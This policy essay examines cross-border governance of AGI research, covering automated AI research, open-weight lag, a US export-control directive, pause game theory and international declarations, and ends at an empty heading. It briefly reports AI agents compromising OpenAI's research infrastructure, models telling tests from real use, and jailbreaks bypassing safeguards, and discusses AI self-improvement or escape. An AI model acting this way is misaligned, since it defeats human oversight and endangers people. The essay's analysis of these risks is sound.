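# Governing AGI research across borders, and the part played by researchers' own perception of risk

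## AGI research and the means of governing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses nearly the same definition, which doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or how wide a range. No agreed test exists, so anyone who needs one has to write their own. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks of the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, with 2050 as the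 median date if so. Without the cost condition, the date would presumably be earlier. A law that applied to "AGI" would face the same problem of definition, which is one reason lawmakers have tended to prefer a compute threshold, a legal line at some amount of computation used in training.

Frontier AI research is work meant to make the most capable general AI systems more capable. It need not aim at AGI, though several of the companies doing it say they are trying to build AGI. Much of it is engineering. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. A failure in any phase can hold up the others.

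Safety research aims to make AI systems controllable, reliable or better understood. Everitt and colleagues list the problems that recur in its agendas, including how to give a system the right goals, how to ensure that it accepts correction when its designers have made a mistake, and how to understand why it makes the decisions it does. Safety research overlaps with frontier research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in one sense and also more commercially useful, so the same work may count as both.

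Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, including work on their own successors. In recursive self-improvement, each generation of systems would build a better one with little human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from staff writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. It warns that full recursive self-improvement could raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

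### Who does frontier research

At the end of 2026, a few companies in a few countries do most AGI research. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain a share of the work. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the leading developers. France and a few other countries have companies that train capable general models on smaller budgets. Universities supply ideas and train researchers, but they can rarely pay for the largest training runs.

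Chinese companies in particular have released many of their strongest systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers almost anywhere can therefore start from a model close to the frontier, even though frontier models are trained in only a few places.

Nobody keeps a register of people with the skills AGI research requires, and any count depends heavily on who qualifies. OpenAI calls every member of its research organisation a "researcher", including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. By that definition, the leading companies together probably employ several thousand researchers, and the worldwide total, including smaller laboratories and universities, may reach the low tens of thousands. Far fewer could lead a frontier training run from design to finished model, more likely hundreds than thousands. These are order-of-magnitude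 guesses based on the size of the companies. Even on a generous guess, the group is smaller than the medical profession of a mid-sized country, which is part of the reason to take its members' beliefs seriously as a factor in what happens.

### How far AI already does AI research

The best-known measure is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty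 and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. They found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

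Performance on real assignments is lower. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that in October its agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, but notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from staff learning what to delegate.

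OpenAI's models do less well on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite (Newsroom America), and people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measured the gap at 80% reliability. For the same models, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied, and 41 times as long as Google's data implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. That seems right, but it bears more on how capable the models are than on whether they are improving, and OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months.

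The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Judgement is a weak point too. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar, tentative conclusion from separate experiments.

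It is harder to say how much all this speeds up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt by an outsider to measure it. According to The Rundown AI's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR ran no controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anyone trying to govern automated research from outside will face this difficulty early.

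For now, people still choose the direction of research. OpenAI's September report states that the company's staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

### Governance, policy, and research that never becomes a product

Governance covers all the ways of steering conduct, including treaties, laws, company rules, funding conditions and professional norms. "Policy" is a narrower term for a stated rule or programme that a government, international body or company has adopted. If researchers in a laboratory would think badly of a colleague who skipped a safety test, that norm governs safety testing even if the laboratory has no policy on it. Everitt and colleagues similarly observe that corporations, universities and professional bodies often end up doing "private" regulation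 through guidelines and technical standards.

Rules for AGI research can be binding, meaning that a court or public authority can punish a breach, or voluntary, meaning that whoever made them can drop them at any time. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage risk as its models grow more capable. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. A company can halt its own computers within the hour, which few regulators can do, but it can also rewrite its framework the week before a launch.

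For AGI, the most important distinction is between rules on products and rules on research. Product rules apply when somebody sells a system or puts it into service. They suit cars and medicines reasonably well, because an unreleased prototype mostly endangers the people working on it. But an AI system can pose wider dangers while it is still in development. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training, and restored it with heavy restrictions. A rule that took effect at the point of sale would not have covered this incident, which arose during research on the company's own machines. Some product laws, including the EU's AI Act, deliberately exempt research.

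The same report suggests that restricting research on one model may shift computing power to others. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might have cyberattack abilities that the company's own safety framework classes as critical, and it confined work on Astra to more secure environments. In the following week the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI cautiously interprets this as substitution, with researchers finding other uses for the machines. The restriction may well have achieved its purpose of securing one model, but it did little to slow frontier research as a whole.

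### What risk perception is

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is. People discussing AI researchers' attitudes regularly confuse it with related concepts, and four things in particular need to be distinguished.

The actual risk depends on facts about the systems and the world, regardless of what anyone believes. The risk of a catastrophe that has never happened cannot be calculated from past frequencies.

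The probability a person states when asked depends on the wording of the question and the period it covers. An estimate of 5% within ten years is very different from an estimate of 5% ever. The stated number may also poorly reflect what the person thinks, since many people have no settled estimate until asked.

The risk a person worries about most may not be the one they consider most likely. A researcher might give human extinction a 2% chance and mass fraud a 90% chance, yet worry more about extinction. Another with the same estimates might focus on fraud because they regard extinction as too speculative to think about.

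What a person is willing to do depends on the perceived danger, but also on what the person would lose by acting and what the action would change. Suppose a scientist puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and believes that resigning would reduce it only to 9.99%, because the employer would soon find a replacement. A colleague who also puts it at 10%, but believes that resigning would start a wave of departures, has a much stronger reason to leave. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries about the risks of the work but continues to do it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that Pachocki warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown while the company was describing its progress towards AI that improves itself. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a person can want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

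### Three claims and an early review

The argument that researchers' perception of risk matters to international governance rests on three claims. AGI research needs international governance because a few countries do the work, but its dangers would spread to others. No policy can name every dangerous case in advance, because research keeps producing things its drafters had never seen. Where the policy leaves a case open, researchers largely decide what happens, so their perception of the risk affects the outcome.

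Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If a treaty could list every dangerous experiment and inspectors could enforce the list, researchers' private opinions would matter little. If the list inevitably had gaps but a regulator could rule on new cases within days, the regulator's perception of risk would be the one that mattered. One objection to the claim about researchers is that most of them are employees, and executives set budgets and can move a reluctant scientist to another project. In the claim's favour, researchers usually see a strange result first, their skills are scarce, and somebody has to decide whether the result is worth reporting to management.

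As AI agents take over building and running experiments, fewer people may be present when something odd happens. Each remaining person's judgement then matters more, and what the agents have learned to flag or ignore begins to replace some human caution.

Parts of the argument predate current AI systems. The public policy section of Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review of AGI already included a call for a global regulatory body. It also presented the opposing view that external measures such as regulation may backfire because researchers will look for ways around them, and that measures that make researchers want to build safe AI are more likely to succeed, alone or combined with rules. Suggestions included conferences and groups that openly promote safety, pressure from funders who want safe systems, and less talk of a race that somebody will win. The review also reported increasing rhetoric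 about an AI "arms race" between states.

The review by Everitt and colleagues covered both international governance and researchers' motives, but mostly as rival remedies. Its survey of policy did not discuss how the two could complement each other, with motives settling the cases that rules must leave open. There was also little policy to survey. Everitt and colleagues wrote that "it could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist", since governments seldom separated AGI from AI in general, and their policy on AI in general was mostly funding and early work on ethics.

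## Why one country's rules are not enough

The case for governing AGI research internationally has four premises. The worst harms would cross borders. The knowledge, people, computing power and model weights behind the research can move between countries, so a strict national rule may shift the work abroad instead of stopping it. A state or company that slows down alone loses out while its rivals gain. An agreement can change those incentives, because each party loses less by holding back when the others do too.

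All four premises are necessary to the argument. If the harms stayed within the country that caused them, each country could decide for itself how much risk to take. If the research couldn't move, the few countries that host it could regulate it for everyone. Without the premise about agreements, the argument would show a problem but no way to solve it.

### Harms that cross borders

The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, since people in every country run much the same software. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026)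 reported that a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had strong abilities of the same kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other tests support the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Zhipu's decision to publish the model affected all of Firefox's more than 200 million users around the world.

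Claims about larger dangers are harder to test. An engineered virus would spread across borders as natural ones do, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control could copy itself to computers abroad, but nobody has seen a catastrophe of either kind. The argument therefore relies on how these harms would spread. It shows that such a catastrophe would be international, but not how likely it is. Many other harms, such as those from an unfair hiring system, stay mostly within one country, and national law can deal with them.

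### What can move, and how fast

Model weights cross borders most easily. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, so the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a national restriction on access would hold. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

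How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, reaches that figure by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures give no reason to think that a national rule could keep a capability out of other countries' hands for years.

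Knowledge can spread even when a developer keeps its weights secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes researchers gossiping, changing employers, and reconstructing methods from public information. Knowing that something can be done also helps a great deal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, o1, several other laboratories had their own within months.

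Researchers also move between countries, at present mostly to the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and another that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. The article argues that policies which make American laboratories unwilling to hire foreigners will push talent abroad. That is plausible, and China recruits actively, but researchers' willingness to cross borders for good jobs doesn't show that they would leave because of safety rules. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power, so a safety rule would have to be very burdensome to make most researchers leave.

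Computing power is the hardest to move. Since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Companies can rent machines in another country and smugglers can carry chips, but nobody can move a large data centre quickly. But the amount of new capacity doubles about every nine months, so companies regularly get the chance to build elsewhere.

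Model weights and methods cross national borders more easily than people and machines do. A strict national rule would therefore probably do more to let foreign rivals catch up than to drive laboratories abroad.

### Distillation

Developers who are behind catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a leader's stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

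People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory council, considers it almost certain that Chinese laboratories closed much of the gap this way.

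Epoch AI is more cautious. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a somewhat smaller model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored only 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, which is valuable but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage. Learning to reason also takes a lot of trial and error that a developer has to run for itself. And distillation, like copying published methods, mainly helps a laboratory catch up, while getting ahead requires it to invent something.

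### A three-month lead and a six-month pause

Suppose a leading country is ahead of a rival by three months of work at the normal pace, and the leader stops frontier research for six months while the rival carries on. If the rival does all its own research at the normal pace, it catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the pause ends. If both then continue at that pace, the old leader never catches up. A slower rival, working at a fraction *r* of the normal pace, would draw level after 3/*r* months, so it stays behind throughout the pause only if it works at less than half the normal pace.

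A follower that only copies still reaches 3 after three months, because the leader has already made those advances. It then has nothing left to copy, so the two are level when the leader resumes. If each advance takes three months to copy, the leader regains its full lead by month nine.

Most followers presumably do some of their own research and some copying. If a share *s* of the follower's pace comes from its own research, and the rest comes from copying while the leader is ahead, the follower catches up at month three and continues at pace *s*. It is therefore 3*s* months ahead when the pause ends. The leader, back at full pace and copying nothing, needs another 3*s*/(1 − *s*) months to catch up.

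| Share of the follower's pace from its own research | Follower's lead when the pause ends | When the old leader draws level again |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | never |
| 80% | 2.4 months | month 18 |
| 50% | 1.5 months | month 9 |
| 0% | none | it never falls behind |

The answer thus depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. The fairly steady gap between open and closed models doesn't reveal it, because a follower that copied everything with a three-month delay would trail by three months, and so would one that started three months late and did all its own work. Some evidence suggests that followers don't only copy. DeepSeek has devised new algorithms, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. But many of the most notable advances came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power.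 The middle rows of the table seem more likely than the top or bottom row.

The three-month estimate of the lead may also be too low. Raschka compared public models and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If the lead were actually six months, even a fully independent follower would catch up only on the last day of the pause. Automated research could instead shorten the catch-up time, since a follower whose models improved during the pause could use them to work faster.

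A company that pauses alone is in a worse position than a country that does so, because the company's nearest rival may be in the same city. National law can solve that part of the problem. Restraint also isn't always expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May even though it had kept Mythos Preview from the general public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But Anthropic was holding back a product, not its research, and the claim that slowing down alone is costly is much stronger for a long halt in research than for a staged release.

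### What an agreement would change

If one country is three months ahead of another and both pause for six months, it will still be three months ahead when they resume. Each may prefer a joint pause to a race that both consider dangerous, but prefer racing to pausing alone. An agreement lets each country pause on the condition that the other does too.

A pause can work without perfect compliance. If the leader is three months ahead and the pause lasts six months, a rival that secretly worked at a third of its normal pace would gain two months and still be behind. Inspectors would have to catch anyone working at half pace or more, which would be enough to close the gap. In a twelve-month pause, that threshold would fall to a quarter, so longer pauses need better inspection. Detecting cheating is the hard part of designing any treaty, and in formal models of races, the temptation to cheat depends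 heavily on each side's beliefs about the danger.

A government that expects to win the AGI race and thinks winning is safe gains nothing from an agreement, because a joint pause would only delay its victory. No one has tested the premise on frontier AI, though more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

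### The directive of 12 June 2026

A state that is home to the leading companies can affect people far beyond its borders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The two share one underlying model. Fable was on general release with extra safeguards, while only selected users had Mythos.

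The order was legally an export control. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model to a foreign person anywhere. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Its legal basis was uncertain, because the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

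US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

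The order expressly included Anthropic's own foreign employees, who lost access to both models. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order did not ban Anthropic from employing foreigners, but a general rule of this kind could come close to doing so. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that such a rule might make frontier development illegal, because so many foreigners work on the models at all the major laboratories.

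The controls lasted 18 days. A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The wording in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows that the letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for that model. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The settlement covered only these two models, and Just Security warns that the government could take similar action against any laboratory's next model. The government had already asked OpenAI to limit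 GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

So Washington could cut off users around the world within hours, without a treaty. But it controlled access only to American models, and Chinese developers could continue their own research. The cutoff also made Europeans wary of depending on American suppliers. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described the European Union negotiating with the US government for access to a private company's models, after even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been cut off. Politicians from France's Gabriel Attal to the Netherlands' Geert Wilders amplified calls for "AI sovereignty", according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump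 administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, expected such ambitions to hinder American plans to export AI. If they also lead more countries to build frontier models, more countries will have to sign any eventual agreement.

### Objections

The small number of countries doing frontier work makes an international agreement easier to negotiate, but it does not remove the need for one, even if the June directive makes national law look sufficient. The United States and China have received about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so two national laws could cover most of the machines. Neither government, though, has much reason to pass a strict law without knowing what the other will do, and if they coordinate their laws, they have made an international agreement. An American law alone would help only for a time, perhaps three to seven months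 judging by the open-weight figures. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

Others argue that a developer who takes safety seriously should stay in front, so that a careful developer is the first to encounter dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview is the best example in their favour, because Anthropic's lead gave defenders about five months to find and fix flaws before a similarly capable model was free to download. But the leader has to use its lead for caution, and a three-month lead over an independent rival working at the same pace allows only a three-month pause. If the safety work takes two years, a lead of the present size is too short. A leader whose discoveries reach its rivals within months also speeds them up by racing ahead. It is also unclear which developer is the careful one, since several companies would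 claim to be.

The worry that global rules would entrench incumbents and powerful states is harder to answer. Large companies can afford licences and audits, and they often help write the standards. Bove reported that after the June dispute Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on how to assess weaknesses in frontier models. Powerful states can shape treaties in a similar way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from having the weapons. A treaty on AGI research written in Washington and Beijing might well preserve both countries' lead. Its drafters could exempt small developers and promise other countries a share of the benefits, but those countries would have to trust the promise. Still, powerful states also set the terms without a treaty, as the Europeans discovered in June.

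Another objection is that governments should put their effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. Someone who agrees might conclude that patching software and preparing institutions will achieve more than limiting research that will leak anyway. The short lag between closed and open-weight models supports this view, because new capabilities seem to arrive within months whatever the limits, and society has to be prepared for them.

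But resilience also has weaknesses. In the Firefox experiment, the model could use the security fixes to attack people who hadn't yet received them. Some catastrophes would leave no chance to recover and do better next time. Resilience also depends partly on other countries. For example, ENISA, which helps Europe defend its networks, lost access to two of the strongest models available because of an American order. Limits and resilience may compete for money and political attention, but they work well together because defenders can use whatever time a limit gains.

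### A say for those exposed

Another argument holds that people whom a decision puts at serious risk should have a say in it, even if it would turn out well without them. The researchers and executives who decide how fast to develop AGI are in a handful of countries, and most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophic mistake can't vote in any of them. Even if American law on AGI research were excellent, a Kenyan or a Bolivian could reasonably object to having had no part in making it.

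It is less clear what kind of say they should have. If everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, activities such as air travel would be impossible. A right to information and consultation is a much weaker demand, and governments could exercise it through an international body, although some governments represent their own people poorly. Giving people a say would not always lead to more caution. The European politicians who protested in June were calling for AI of their own. People in poor countries might reasonably value cheap medical advice and tutoring above a small reduction in a remote danger. An international body that listened to them could permit more research than a worried American regulator would, and anyone who relies on the argument from legitimacy has to accept that possibility.

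## What governments and scientists have agreed across borders

Since 2023, governments and scientists have produced many international assessments, statements and declarations on AI. None of them limits AGI research, but they show how far people in rival countries agree about the danger and what their governments have been willing to promise.

### Shared evidence

Governments can hardly agree on rules while their advisers disagree about the facts, so at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and an advisory panel of people nominated by governments and international bodies commented on the drafts. The report lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, although American researchers helped write it and several American companies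 reviewed it. No Chinese developer is listed as a reviewer. The report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to act on its findings.

Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards were improving but still had serious limits. Tricking a model into harmful output had become harder, but users could still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Tests before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguished a test from real use. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The report dates quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates Mythos Preview, and if time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual editions.

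The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and they serve as individuals. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, added that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious use. The first full report is due in 2027. The panel's mandate is strictly scientific, so governments discuss policy and share practices in a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and has no power to make rules.

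The two assessments reach similar conclusions about safeguards, but neither independently confirms the other, because Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, and both draw on published research. The UN panel mainly adds political standing, since its mandate comes from the General Assembly rather than the attendees of one summit.

### What Chinese and Western researchers have endorsed together

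In May 2026 Singapore's government brought researchers together for two days to agree on what AI safety research should do next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of that meeting. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all of whom took part as individuals. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. Some work at state institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and China, but no contributor is listed with a US government affiliation.

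The contributors' priorities cover assessing risks, building reliable systems, controlling them, and preparing society for failures. Several concern frontier research directly, including evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control, and ways to check the AI systems developers now use to supervise other AI systems. The contributors also acknowledge that better methods won't be enough. Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers lack strong incentives to use them.

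The contributors call the document a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", which probably made it easier to agree on. They argue that sharing research on managing risks often benefits everyone and gives away little competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception may be large, judging by how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research.

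The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone further. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met in this series since October 2023, and their statements concern what governments and developers should do. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University endorsed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
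- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

They also asked governments to require registration of training runs above certain thresholds. A later meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that governments could verify.

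The line on self-improvement applies inside a laboratory, long before there is a product. But it is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic are automating AI research while their staff still set its direction, so both could say that people have approved the work. If a researcher signs off on a plan and agents then run a thousand experiments, it is a matter of opinion whether the approval was explicit.

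At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, a much broader group launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters include more than 300 prominent figures and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They asked governments to have red lines in force by the end of 2026. In early December, governments had no agreement on red lines.

### Declarations by governments

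At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a promise that applies to research as well as to released models. They undertook to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep it below those levels. Each company chooses its own levels, and nobody can enforce the promise. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards testers easily bypassed, but whether the release broke the promise depends on a limit that Zhipu was free to set.

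After Seoul the summits moved away from frontier risks. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks held in hotels around the city because the main programme had no room for them. The Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a text with 86 signatures, including those of the United States and China, but no concrete commitments to regulate (The Daily Tribune, *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*). Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, called the Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" (Dawn, 2026). The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

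The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a voluntary scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies report how they manage risks. Its members updated the scheme in May 2026. A month later, their leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the scheme, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

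One existing treaty on AI is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed immediately, but China did not. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and generally lets members exempt research on systems not yet available for use.

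On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

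Two weeks later, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and wanted shared regional pools of AI chips. The summit's Call to Action urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Governments outside the frontier evidently want both safety and a larger share of the technology, and a framework that offered them only restrictions would have trouble attracting them.

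### Talks between the United States and China

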